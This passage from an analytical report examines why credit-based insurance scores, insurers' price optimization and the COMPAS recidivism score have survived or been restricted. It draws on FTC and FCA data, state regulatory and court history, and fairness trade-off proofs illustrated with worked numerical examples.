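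Its figures do count against one popular explanation, that poorer drivers claim for small dents that richer drivers pay for themselves. The other person files a liability claim, yet the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers cost 2.2 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth for injuries to others. If low scorers were mainly filing extra small claims, their average claim should have been smaller, but for most types of cover it barely varied with the score. The explanation could still account for part of the gap in property damage, because better-off drivers may sometimes pay privately for a dent in someone else's car.

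### How much of the effect is race?

A score can predict claims partly by standing in for race. Suppose drivers in group A cost $500 a year in claims with a high score and $600 with a low one, while drivers in group B, who live on busier roads, cost $600 and $700. Within each group, low scorers cost $100 more than high scorers. But if 80% of group A and only 20% of group B have high scores, and the groups are the same size, high scorers cost $520 on average and low scorers $680. An insurer that ignores the groups will see a gap of $160, and $60 of it arises because most high scorers belong to group A and most low scorers to group B.

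The FTC looked for this extra amount by estimating the effect of scores twice, with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. It then calculated how much scores changed each group's average predicted cost under each estimate.

| | African American | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic white | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the group's median score among all customers | 23rd percentile | 32nd | 54th | 52nd |
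| Change in predicted cost from using scores | +10% | +4.2% | −1.6% | −4.9% |
| The same change after removing the stand-in effect | +8.9% | +3.5% | −1.4% | −4.8% |

About a ninth of the increase for African Americans, and a sixth for Hispanics, came from the score standing in for race, ethnicity or income. Scores also predicted claims within each racial group, which they could not do if they were only a disguised measure of race. This stand-in effect was largest for comprehensive cover, which includes theft, but the FTC had no good measure of how theft risk varied by area. There was no sign of the effect for property damage liability.

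Insurers could use these results to answer a charge of proxy discrimination, saying that the score was not a proxy for race in any important sense. Their critics were complaining about disparate impact, and could use the same results to say that African Americans would still pay about 9% more if the proxy effect were gone, and that neighbourhood income, age and sex explained little of the racial gap in scores.

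The FTC also tried to build a fairer score. It made a baseline model from 15 of 180 credit variables, then tried several alternatives, including one built only from the records of white customers and one that gave less weight to variables with large racial differences. None narrowed the racial gaps without losing predictive power. The FTC did not rule out that someone else could do it, but the result weakened the hope that a technical fix would remove the need for a political choice.

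Even if credit scores predict claims accurately, insurers may not be charging the right amount for them. The Consumer Federation of America's *Insurance Companies Charge 79% More To Safe Drivers in Washington State* (2021) reports that good drivers with poor credit paid 79% more on average than good drivers with excellent credit, and that State Farm charged them nearly three times as much. The average is within the range of cost differences that Texas and the FTC measured, but State Farm's increase is well above it. The comparison is rough, because the credit categories differ and the cost data are about twenty years older. Still, a regulator who accepts that scores predict claims could reasonably ask State Farm to justify the size of its surcharge.

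### Limits almost everywhere, bans almost nowhere

Most of the regulation came before the best evidence. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) adopted its model law in 2002. By June 2006, a year before the FTC published its study, every state except Pennsylvania and Vermont had restricted insurers' use of credit information in some way, and 27 of those 48 states had copied the model law or come close. The study can't have led to these rules, though it may have helped to defend them later.

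The usual state conditions, such as the rule against relying on credit alone, come from this model. It also requires insurers to tell applicants that they will check their credit, and to recalculate the premium if the credit bureau corrects a mistake. Insurers must file their scoring models with the regulator, which dealt with part of the secrecy problem.

Customers have to request the exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", which Kiviat reads as an attempt to separate misfortune from irresponsibility, so a driver who never reads the notice about them gets no exception. Under the Michigan Legislature's *The Insurance Code of 1956*, for example, a driver whose credit suffered because of a listed event, such as a divorce, must send the insurer a written request. The insurer can demand documents, ask for proof that the event damaged her credit, and turn down requests made more than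 60 days after she applied or renewed. Once it has enough evidence, it must answer within 30 days.

Outright bans in car insurance are much rarer. Hawaii and Massachusetts bar insurers from using credit to set rates, and California's rate regulation has the same effect. New Jersey also had an effective ban but had dropped it by 2007. Maryland's ban covers home insurance, though the FTC reported that the state also barred car insurers from using credit histories for existing customers.

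Michigan is harder to classify. Bankrate's *Michigan car insurance reform bill promised fairer premiums* lists credit scores among the factors that the state banned in 2019, and opponents of bans also count Michigan as a state with one. The statute forbids car insurers to set rates by a person's "credit score", which it defines as the number from 300 to 850 that a credit bureau assigns to measure credit risk. Lenders use that number. But the statute lets insurers use a separately defined "insurance score", which predicts insurance losses from credit information, if they meet certain conditions.

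On a plain reading, Michigan banned the lenders' score and left the insurers' score in use. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill 5990* (2022) would have barred rates based on "credit information, credit score, or insurance score", which suggests that its sponsors saw a gap in the law. Legislators sometimes repeat a rule to be safe, so the bill isn't proof. But the legislature can ban a practice directly, as it did in 2026 when it outlawed price optimization in car insurance.

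### Washington's ban by rule

Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, tried to ban credit scoring without the legislature. In early 2021, lawmakers were considering a bill to ban the practice. Insurers' witnesses warned that premiums would rise for most people, and cited an Arkansas study in which more than 60% of customers benefited from the use of credit. On 23 March, Kreidler issued an emergency rule that temporarily banned credit scoring in car, home and renters' insurance. He argued that people in financial trouble because of the pandemic needed protection.

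Insurers' trade associations sued. In April a judge refused to suspend the rule and thought that Kreidler probably had good cause and the necessary authority, according to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2021). By mid-May more than fifty companies, including the ten largest car insurers, had submitted new rates, although the industry had said that many could not do so in time (PropertyCasualty360, *Emergency order regarding credit scoring*, 2021). Kreidler expected about as many customers to pay more as to pay less.

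The ban took effect on 20 June and lasted less than four months. On 8 October a court ruled that Kreidler had lacked good cause to skip the usual period of public comment. Three days earlier, he had proposed an ordinary version of the rule. The Washington Legal Foundation's *State Insurance Commission's Assault on Risk-Based Auto Rates* (2022), a critic's account, reports that he adopted it on 1 February 2022 after learning that legislators were trying to take away his power to make such rules. The new rule was due to start in March, but litigation kept it on hold.

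Judge Indu Thomas struck down Kreidler's rule on 29 July 2022. She found that he had followed the correct procedure and had not acted arbitrarily. She said the record contained credible information that credit scoring is discriminatory, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Washington Commissioner Exceeded Authority on Credit Score Ban* (2022). Kreidler lost because a specific state statute allowed insurers to use credit scores, and a commissioner can't forbid by rule what the legislature has permitted. He agreed to a final order in August and did not appeal.

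The dispute did not divide neatly along party lines. Mark Mullet, the Democrat who chaired the state senate's insurance committee, welcomed the ruling. In the Washington Senate Democrats' *Mullet court ruling reaffirms use of credit scores in insurance rates* (2022), he said that people with strong credit histories should keep the low rates "they had earned and which they deserved".

The evidence on the ban's effects is better for home insurance than for car insurance. Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Protection*, studied 70 million home insurance policies and found that homeowners with low credit paid 24% more than those with high credit for identical cover. They used Washington's ban as a natural experiment and found that it considerably weakened the link between credit and price. So even a ban lasting only a few months can change what people pay. The result doesn't show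 whether the average premium rose, or whether car insurers responded in the same way.

Insurance agents say the total did rise. In PIA Western Alliance's *Washington Commissioner Wants Credit Scoring Studied* (2025), an ally of the agents' group says premiums "shot up" during the ban, but gives no figures. High scorers probably paid more to cover the cuts for low scorers, but that alone would not raise the total. Kreidler's successor, Patty Kuderer, backed a bill in 2025 to study the question with Washington data. She accepted that insurers' claims about prediction "may be true" but said her duty was to make sure insurers did not discriminate.

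### Proposals in 2026

Georgia's insurance commissioner-elect, Keisha Waites, goes further than Kuderer. After Democrats won the state's elections in November 2026, she said she hoped to work with the legislature to ban the use of credit scores and ZIP codes, because they "have nothing to do with calculating your risk". In response, the R Street Institute's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026) cites the FTC's finding that the scores predict claims, and warns that a ban would raise premiums for most Georgians, especially older people.

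Waites is wrong about prediction, at least on the Texas and federal evidence. R Street's reply also has gaps. It says the scores are not unfairly discriminatory because they contain no personal information, but that doesn't address the racial differences the FTC measured in the same report. It also cites a warning that Washington's ban could raise premiums by up to 60% at some companies, which was an insurance agency's worst-case forecast rather than a measured result.

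Michigan's current proposal, *Senate Bill No. 328* (Michigan Legislature, 2025), would, as introduced, make insurers cut every car insurance premium by 10% without changing how they use credit scores. If a high scorer pays $1,000 and a low scorer $1,400, they would then pay $900 and $1,260, so the low scorer would still pay 40% more. A Senate committee approved the bill five to three in June 2026, and it was then waiting for a vote of the full Senate. The insurers' trade association replied that Michigan companies pay out $1.04 in claims and expenses for every dollar of premium (Cueto, 2026, *Insurance group urges Michigan Senate to reject auto rate bill*).

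### Why the scores survived

Accuracy affected the outcome in Texas. Montemayor left unusually clear evidence of what he would have done otherwise. He would have had grounds to ban credit scores if they had added nothing to prediction, and he backed down when they did. But accuracy was decisive because Texas law made it the test. Hawaii and Massachusetts both ban the use of credit in car insurance, and there is no good reason to think it predicts claims any worse there.

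Inherited law best explains why commissioners keep losing. Montemayor thought the cost standard kept him from acting, and Kreidler lost in court because of a statute, even though the judge took his evidence of discrimination seriously. Inherited law doesn't explain why so few legislatures have changed the law. The fairness and interests explanations do better there. Legislators could answer complaints about blameless people with exceptions instead of a ban. Insurers fought Kreidler in court even though more than fifty companies had filed new rates within weeks, so the work of complying probably wasn't their main worry. Insurers also had the support of people with high scores.

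A study of car insurance in Washington during the ban would help to separate these explanations if it showed who paid more and who paid less by income and race as well as by credit score. If nearly all the savings went to people who were better off than those who paid more, the case for a ban would be much weaker. If the ban mostly helped poor drivers, legislators would find it harder to rely on exceptions for divorce and illness.

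The other is what happens in Georgia. The state already has a version of the model law, and Waites plans to go through the legislature, so a shortage of legal authority shouldn't stop her. If Georgia passes a ban while the evidence on prediction stays the same, neither accuracy nor inherited law can explain the change. A defeat would be less informative, because either the scores' accuracy or the insurers' lobbying could explain it.

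## Does the legal test decide? Price optimization in insurance

In 2005 Texas's insurance commissioner told legislators that he had no legal basis for banning credit scores, because state law allows price differences that reflect expected claims. In September 2026 one of his successors, Amanda Crawford, told insurers that Texas law forbids price optimization. Both disputes involved the same industry, regulators and legal standard, so if that standard decides which practices survive, its effect should be easy to see here.

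### How the software finds a price

An insurer that optimizes prices needs a loss model to estimate what each customer will cost and a demand model to estimate how likely the customer is to stay at each price. Software then tries many sets of prices and keeps the one that best meets the company's goal, such as profit or growth, within limits the company sets.

Suppose two drivers each have an expected loss of $900 and fixed expenses of $100. Variable costs, such as commission, take 15% of the premium, and the cost-based premium allows 5% for profit. That premium is (900 + 100) / 0.8 = $1,250 for each driver. The insurer makes $62.50 on a driver who renews at $1,250. If it raises the premium by 8%, to $1,350, it makes $147.50, provided the driver stays.

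| | Chance of renewing at $1,250 | Expected profit | Chance of renewing at $1,350 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who rarely shops around | 90% | $56 | 85% | $125 |
| Driver who compares prices | 90% | $56 | 35% | $52 |

The insurer maximizes profit by charging the first driver $1,350 and the second $1,250. To justify $1,350 on cost, it would need an expected loss of $980, but its own loss model predicts $900.

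Now suppose a third driver's low credit score raises her expected loss to $1,080. Her premium is (1,080 + 100) / 0.8 = $1,475, which is $225 more than the cost-based premium of the other two. That difference is more than twice the loyalty surcharge, and the legal test allows it because her expected claims are higher.

Insurers use the demand model in three ways, according to the NAIC. Individual optimization sets a separate price for each policy. Hybrid optimization multiplies the cost-based premium by an extra factor from the demand model. Ratebook optimization, the version most American insurers defend, only adjusts the factors already in the pricing plan, such as those for age or territory. The Casualty Actuarial Society argued that the ratebook version never charges different premiums to customers with the same risk profile.

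That is true but doesn't fully answer the legal objection, because the standard also requires price differences between classes to match differences in cost. If drivers over 60 rarely shop around and the software raises their age factor by 5% for that reason, they all pay the same, but more than their costs support.

### Maryland's bulletin and the Allstate filing

Maryland's insurance code forbids unfair discrimination in premiums between customers "having like insuring or risk characteristics". On 31 October 2014, the state's regulator issued a bulletin applying this rule to price optimization, which it defined as varying premiums by anything other than the risk of loss. One model it described considered whether a customer had complained, since people who complain are less likely to accept an increase. A customer who hadn't complained could therefore pay more than one who had, even if their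 risk was the same. Insurers had until 1 January 2015 to stop and file new rates.

According to an Insurance Journal column, the regulator supported its position by citing *Insurance Commissioner v. Engelman*, a 1997 decision of Maryland's highest court. Another Maryland court, in *People's Insurance v. Allstate*, later relied on *Engelman* for the rule that judges should ordinarily uphold the commissioner's final order if it is legally correct and reasonably supported by the evidence. An insurer challenging a rejected filing would probably have had to show that the regulator had misread the statute.

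In Washington, Insurance Commissioner Mike Kreidler's office warned insurers against price optimization in a July 2015 advisory. Seven years later, a judge struck down his ban on credit scores because a statute specifically allowed insurers to use them. No such statute protected price optimization.

Maryland's regulators already knew the practice from a filing Allstate made in 2013. Allstate had recalculated the risk of its roughly 93,000 car insurance customers in the state with a new model, and found that more than half were paying too much. It proposed to move premiums gradually towards the new figures, at a pace that depended partly on "retention models" of how each customer would react. Regulators asked for more detail, and Allstate supplied figures for every policy, which journalists from The Markup (2020) and Consumer Reports used to work out what the plan would have done.

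| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Current premium for six months | $3,611 | $1,885 |
| Increase that the new risk model supported | $1,165 | $1,167 |
| Increase that Allstate proposed | $706 | $86 |

The Markup's method note (2020) shows that whether an increase was large or small depended mainly on what the customer already paid. Most increases stopped at about 5%, but customers who paid more than about $1,900 and were due a large increase could face 20%. Fewer than 2% of policies fell into that group. The effect was bigger on customers Allstate thought it was overcharging. No discount exceeded half a percent, and the typical overcharged customer was paying $150 too much and would have got back $1.92.

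A Maryland official rejected Allstate's filing in May 2014 because it did not treat customers with the same risk equally. Allstate says it withdrew the plan. The public database also lists it as withdrawn, although the state says the withdrawal came after its denial letter. In February 2015 Allstate told Louisiana's regulators that no state had disapproved the model.

Allstate's defence was stronger than this history suggests. Insurers had always used judgment to soften large price changes, and Allstate's lawyer argued that the algorithm replaced this ad hoc habit with a uniform calculation. In all the examples above, the proposed premium lay between the old price and the price the risk model supported. The regulator objected to the reason some customers moved towards the risk model's price faster than others.

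### The commissioners' white paper

The NAIC's white paper of November 2015 tried to define how much judgment regulators should allow. Its task force recommended that states accept a rate between the current one and the cost-based one if the insurer has reasonable, cost-related grounds, and that customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same cover. It also considered four practices unfairly discriminatory: pricing based on elasticity of demand, propensity to shop around, "retention adjustment at an individual level", and a customer's tendency to ask questions or complain.

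The phrase "at an individual level" leaves open whether groups are covered. The task force also declined to define price optimization, because companies used the term for so many things. Both choices probably helped the states agree, but they also made it easier for an insurer to call the practice something else. In 2019, Georgia's regulators asked Allstate whether a new plan used price optimization. Allstate said no, partly because the term had no consistent definition, but Georgia rejected the plan anyway.

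The paper does not bind any state, and its model bulletin only restates existing law. Regulators can issue such a bulletin quickly, without a legislative vote, but it gives them no new power to find out what insurers are doing. The task force conceded that regulators lacked the data to evaluate most insurers' models independently.

### Why nobody agrees on the number of states

In October 2015, Janet Kaminski Leduc, a lawyer on the staff of Connecticut's legislature, counted twelve states and the District of Columbia that had restricted price optimization (*The Use of Price Optimization in Insurance Ratemaking*, 2015). The count left out New York, which had only sent insurers a list of questions. The NAIC's list a month later had sixteen entries, including New York's letter and a Virginia handbook. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Reminds Insurers* (2016) counts eighteen states and the District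 of Columbia, leaving out New York but including Virginia because of a new letter to insurers. The later Insurance Journal column counts at least as many and treats New York as one of the first five states to impose a ban.

Missouri is on the 2016 list of states that had warned insurers, but it is also one of the ten states where The Markup found Allstate plans that mention a retention model. The warning may have covered a narrower practice than Allstate's, or regulators may not have enforced it, and the public filings don't show which.

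Texas joined the list on 2 September 2026 with a bulletin on home and car insurance. The bulletin treats it as a problem whenever two customers with the same risk pay different premiums (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). It was one of five steps that Governor Greg Abbott had ordered on 24 August to make insurance more affordable (Texas Department of Insurance, *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing*, 2026). Crawford summarized it by saying that "insurance is about pricing risk, not pricing the customer". In June her department had issued a similar reminder that decisions made with artificial intelligence must obey existing insurance law, including the ban on unfair discrimination.

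The bulletin did not change Texas law. It mainly removed an excuse for breaking the rule and announced enforcement. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott reminds insurers of Texas price optimization ban* promises enforcement against insurers that break the rule. The Consumer Federation of America, which had campaigned against the practice since 2013, urged other states to follow.

West Virginia did so in October. Its bulletin has the same title as Maryland's from 2014 and an almost identical opening, but Maryland wrote that insurers "are using" price optimization and West Virginia wrote that they "may be using" it. Commissioner Erin Hunter, who took office in July, did not explain her reasons to Insurance Journal (Rabb's article on the bulletin appeared on 3 December). Adding Texas, West Virginia and Michigan, which banned the practice in car insurance by statute in 2026, brings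 the 2016 list to 21 states and the District of Columbia. Rabb's article mentions only eleven other states.

### Does any American insurer do this?

*Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, said no US property or casualty insurer engages in "this discriminatory practice". State Farm also denied using it.

The institute's statement is hard to reconcile with the evidence unless the institute defines the practice narrowly. Nearly half of large insurers told Earnix in 2013 that they used some form of it. In 2016 Allstate claimed to be using retention models in 23 states, including West Virginia, though officials there found no record of one. Insurers may have stopped since then, but the absence of known cases is weak evidence of that if regulators don't know what insurers use. In 2020 New Mexico's officials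 could not say whether Allstate used a retention model in their state, because they normally approve such filings without review.

Lawsuits have produced some evidence that filings did not. Texas drivers sued Allstate in federal court in 2020, alleging that it charged long-standing customers more than identical newer ones (The Markup, 2020). Documents in a California dispute allege that Allstate overcharged loyal customers in the state by $1 billion (The Markup, 2022). Farmers Insurance, which faced a similar California suit from 2015, argued that customers can't sue over state-approved rates, and later settled. If courts accept that defence, a rating law can protect an insurer whose regulator missed the problem.

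### Britain without the cost test

British insurers did not have to show that price differences matched costs, and it became common for them to set prices by how likely a customer was to stay. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, filed a formal complaint about such pricing in several markets in September 2018. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' treatment of customers, opened a study of home and motor insurance the next month.

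The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020) reports that, when setting prices, most firms considered how likely a customer was to switch. Some raised the premium a little at each renewal, which the FCA calls price walking.

| Policy | New customer | Customer of more than five years |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 |
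| Contents only | £56 | £138 |

Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and would have saved £1.2 billion between them at the average price for their risk.

Since 1 January 2022, a home or motor insurer may not offer a renewing customer a higher price than it would offer the same person as a new customer through the same sales channel. An insurer that wants to charge loyal customers more must also raise its prices for new customers, and will lose business to rivals. Unlike the American standard, the rule does not require premiums to follow cost, so insurers can still use demand models in other ways.

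FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) checked the results after three years in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, using policy records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers. In home insurance, existing customers had paid £95 more on average than new ones, and the gap fell to £49. In motor insurance, new customers had paid £21 more, and the gap grew to £109. The FCA also counts the wider motor gap as a success, because renewing drivers are much lower risks on average and had been paying about as much as new customers.

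The rule's effect on overall insurance prices is harder to measure, because claims costs were rising fast and the rule applied to every insurer at once. Chan and colleagues therefore compared types of policy that charged long-standing customers much more before 2022 with types that did not. If the rule lowered prices, the first group should have become cheaper relative to the second.

They estimate that it cut the average motor premium by £6.63, a total saving of about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range from £163 million to £3 billion. The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

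Insurers may also have recovered some money by reducing the cover in their policies. Chan and colleagues found higher cover limits but also, in motor insurance, a larger compulsory excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays). They call the overall effect on quality inconclusive. Fairer Finance, a consumer ratings firm, thinks this conclusion is too generous to the FCA and points to research showing that the number of stripped-down "essentials" policies tripled.

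### The economists' case for charging loyal customers more

Price optimization has a reasonable economic defence. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers who cost $1,000 each to insure, plus $20,000 of overheads. Half will pay up to $1,300 and the other half up to $1,150. At a single price of $1,150 everyone stays, but the insurer collects only $15,000 towards its overheads. At $1,300 it keeps 50 customers and again collects $15,000. If it charges the first half $1,280 and the second half $1,120, everyone stays and it covers its overheads. The second half pay less than they would at either single price, and the first half keep an insurer that would otherwise close.

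The example depends on price-sensitive customers having no better option. The law requires most American drivers to buy insurance, so those who leave one company usually join another, and the surcharge mainly moves money from people who stay to people who shop around.

Economists have a second argument that fits insurance better. When loyal customers are profitable, insurers compete hard for new customers by offering them low prices. Oxera, an economics consultancy, saw no evidence in the FCA's study that insurers' profits were excessive, which suggests that much of the money from loyal customers went on attracting new ones. A ban then removes those low prices for people willing to shop around. The British figures are consistent with this. After the rule, the average price for new home insurance customers rose from £177 to £222, while the average for existing customers stayed at about £272.

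The FCA responds that the competition was wasteful. Firms spent about £2.4 billion a year on attracting business, and customers had to switch repeatedly to avoid paying more. The home insurance results give this argument little support, but the motor results give it some, since the rule seems to have kept average motor prices slightly lower than they would otherwise have been and to have brought prices closer to each customer's risk.

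American actuaries added that optimization spares customers sudden price jumps. The Consumer Federation of America replied that there was no evidence of this, and that an insurer can phase in an increase without a demand model. Allstate could have met its stated aim by phasing in changes at the same pace for everyone, without forecasting who would leave.

### Statute or moral story?

The legal and fairness explanations both predict what happened in the United States. Loyalty doesn't make a customer more expensive to insure, and a loyal customer has done nothing to deserve a surcharge. Officials use both arguments. Maryland's 2014 bulletin is about risk characteristics, while the Maryland Insurance Administration's consumer page, *Price-Optimization*, has the heading "Loyalty shouldn't cost you more!"

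The comparison with credit scores supports the view that the statute decided the outcome. Only about a third of Americans in Barbara Kiviat's survey thought it fair for car insurers to use credit records, so moral unease alone should have threatened both practices, but credit scores passed the statute's cost test and price optimization failed it. Accuracy can't explain the difference, since retention models seem to have worked. Allstate's chief executive told investors in 2013 that price optimization was helping the company keep customers.

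Regulators also acted without settling whom the practice hurt. Consumer groups said it would fall hardest on poor people, who have fewer chances to shop around. In an industry poll, 68% of people earning under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, against 61% of those earning over $100,000. But in another survey, the poorest households were the least likely to have shopped in the past year, at 21% against 26% for the richest. The dispute didn't matter under the cost test, because a surcharge for loyalty fails that test regardless of the customer's income.

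Arkansas is an exception. When The Markup asked why the state allowed Allstate's retention model, a spokesman said its law only forbids insurers from discriminating by race, colour, creed or national origin. Britain had no cost test either, and the practice spread there until the regulator wrote a new rule, which took effect more than three years after the complaint. Shoppers as well as loyal customers told the FCA's researchers that price walking was wrong. The moral objection was therefore strong enough to produce a ban without an older law behind it, though the ban took longer and was narrower.

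But the statute can't explain everything, because regulators let insurers break the cost test in other ways. Many insurers cap increases at renewal, so for a few years two customers with the same risk pay different premiums. The NAIC's white paper accepts that caps can be in the public interest. Agents in some states can also lower a premium slightly within filed limits, and the Insurance Journal column suggests that they may sometimes do so to keep a customer who might leave, which would be price optimization by hand. The difference between a cap and a demand model is mostly moral, since a cap protects customers from a sudden increase, while insurers use a demand model to find customers who won't protect themselves.

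The law also depends on officials to enforce it. Wisconsin's law forbids unfairly discriminatory rates, yet Allstate's plans there mention a retention model. Texas could have issued its bulletin in 2015 but did so only when the governor wanted to be seen acting on the cost of insurance. The statute probably explains why price optimization fared worse than credit scores, while ideas about fairness and politics explain when officials acted and which departures from cost-based pricing they pursued.

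Illinois could soon test the legal explanation, because it gained the power to review car insurance rates in August 2026. Allstate's plans there mention a retention model. If the state now applies a cost test and makes Allstate remove the model, the change in law will be the most likely cause, because the company, the model and public opinion will have changed little. If the model stays, the legal explanation will also have to cover what leads regulators to examine a model.

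## Can a score survive modest accuracy and a charge of bias? Recidivism scores

Price optimization seems to have done what insurers wanted, but it still broke the law in many American states. By contrast, American courts went on using recidivism scores, even though the scores forecast reoffending only moderately well and one of them, COMPAS, has been the standard example of a biased algorithm since 2016.

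### From answers to a score

The simplest tools are checklists that add up points. Suppose one gives 2 points to anyone under 25, 1 point for each earlier conviction (up to four) and 1 point for being out of work. An unemployed 22-year-old with two earlier convictions gets 5 points. The developers check how many past offenders with 5 points were arrested again within two years, and if 55% were, the forecast for this person is 55%. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a widely used commercial checklist, covers ten areas of a person's life, including criminal history, employment and substance use.

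COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) grew out of the LSI-R in the 1990s. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff ask defendants 137 questions after arrest, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs and whether their parents ever went to jail. The software then gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for general and violent reoffending, and labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Each score marks a tenth of a comparison group, so an 8 means the person ranks above about 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

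Northpointe's user guide says the risk scores are based mostly on criminal history. COMPAS also produces a separate assessment of needs, such as housing or drug treatment.

Probation and parole departments used such tools first, to plan supervision and treatment. Courts later began to use them at sentencing and to decide whom to release before trial. The same score can therefore help place one person in a drug programme and help keep another, not yet convicted, in jail.

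### What ProPublica found

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, where judges used COMPAS mainly to decide on pretrial release. The main comparison in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 people scored before trial. The reporters counted a medium or high score as a forecast of reoffending, and they counted a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years as reoffending.

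| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. When only high scores counted as a forecast of reoffending, the ratio between the groups' error rates was larger, with 16% of black defendants who did not reoffend wrongly flagged, against 5% of white ones.

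COMPAS's forecasts were right for only 65% of defendants overall, while a forecast that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55%. Only 20% of the people it flagged as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so. ProPublica also tested how often the ten-point score ranked random pairs of defendants correctly, which is close to measuring AUC, and found that it did so 66% of the time. Northpointe had reported 68% in its own study and cited 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

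A flaw in ProPublica's data made COMPAS's medium and high scores look more accurate than they were. The reporters dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept some who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the true two-year reoffending rate at 36%, not 45%, and finds that the error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. If those two rates hold, only about 52% of defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, not the 61% ProPublica reported. The racial gap in wrong flags remains after the correction.

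### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. The last row of the table broadly supports this claim, since 63% and 59% are close. ProPublica answered that the test looks different to a defendant whom the software wrongly labelled a future criminal. Both sides read the data correctly but used different standards of fairness.

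A hypothetical tool treats two groups of 1,000 people as evenly as possible by Northpointe's standard. In each group, it flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Total flags, if 60% are correct | 500 | 300 |
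| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

As with the 100 prisoners in the earlier example, the gap comes from the different reoffending rates. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × h

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of flags that are correct, and h is the share of reoffenders flagged. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. If two groups have the same v and h but different p, their false positive rates must differ.

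Applied to ProPublica's counts, the formula splits the gap in false positive rates in Broward County into three factors. The difference in reoffending rates alone would have made the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white one. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, which multiplied the gap by another 1.4. Flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which reduced the final ratio to 1.9. A calibrated score with a single cut-off will usually flag a larger share of reoffenders in the group with the higher reoffending rate, so the difference between 72% and 52% is not separate evidence of a biased design.

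Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader version for scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. A score can be calibrated within each group, give reoffenders the same average score in both groups, and do the same for non-reoffenders only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of those exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as software's.

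A county could still choose ProPublica's standard. In the example, it might raise the cut-off for group A until the tool wrongly flagged only 17% of that group's non-reoffenders, or 85 people. Suppose the tool then caught 200 of group A's reoffenders instead of 300, missing 100 more. Flagged people would now have a 70% risk of reoffending in group A and a 60% risk in group B. The county would also be applying different cut-offs by race, which American constitutional law would probably forbid.

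In the same Broward data, COMPAS's results on the two fairness tests are reversed when the groups are men and women. According to Allen Downey's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the error rates for the two sexes were about the same, so COMPAS passes ProPublica's test. But it fails Northpointe's, because only 51% of women with a medium or high score reoffended, compared with 64% of men with those scores. A judge who reads a woman's score as if it were a man's will overestimate her risk. Northpointe offered a version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

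No theorem can settle which standard should take priority. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that reliable flags tend to matter more to the person deciding, and equal error rates to the person judged. The choice also depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova points out that some systems use high scores to offer more help, in which case a false positive may be a benefit. Both standards use recorded arrests to measure reoffending, although arrests partly reflect where police patrol.

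### Volunteers, and a rule with two facts

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked whether COMPAS's complexity was justified. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, with details such as age, sex, current charge and past offences, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

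Dressel and Farid also built a simple statistical model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the model performed almost identically to COMPAS in both accuracy and racial bias. The formula would lead one to expect the racial gap as long as reoffending rates differ between races. The accuracy result is more embarrassing for the company, because it suggests that its long questionnaire and secret scoring method add little accuracy beyond those two facts.

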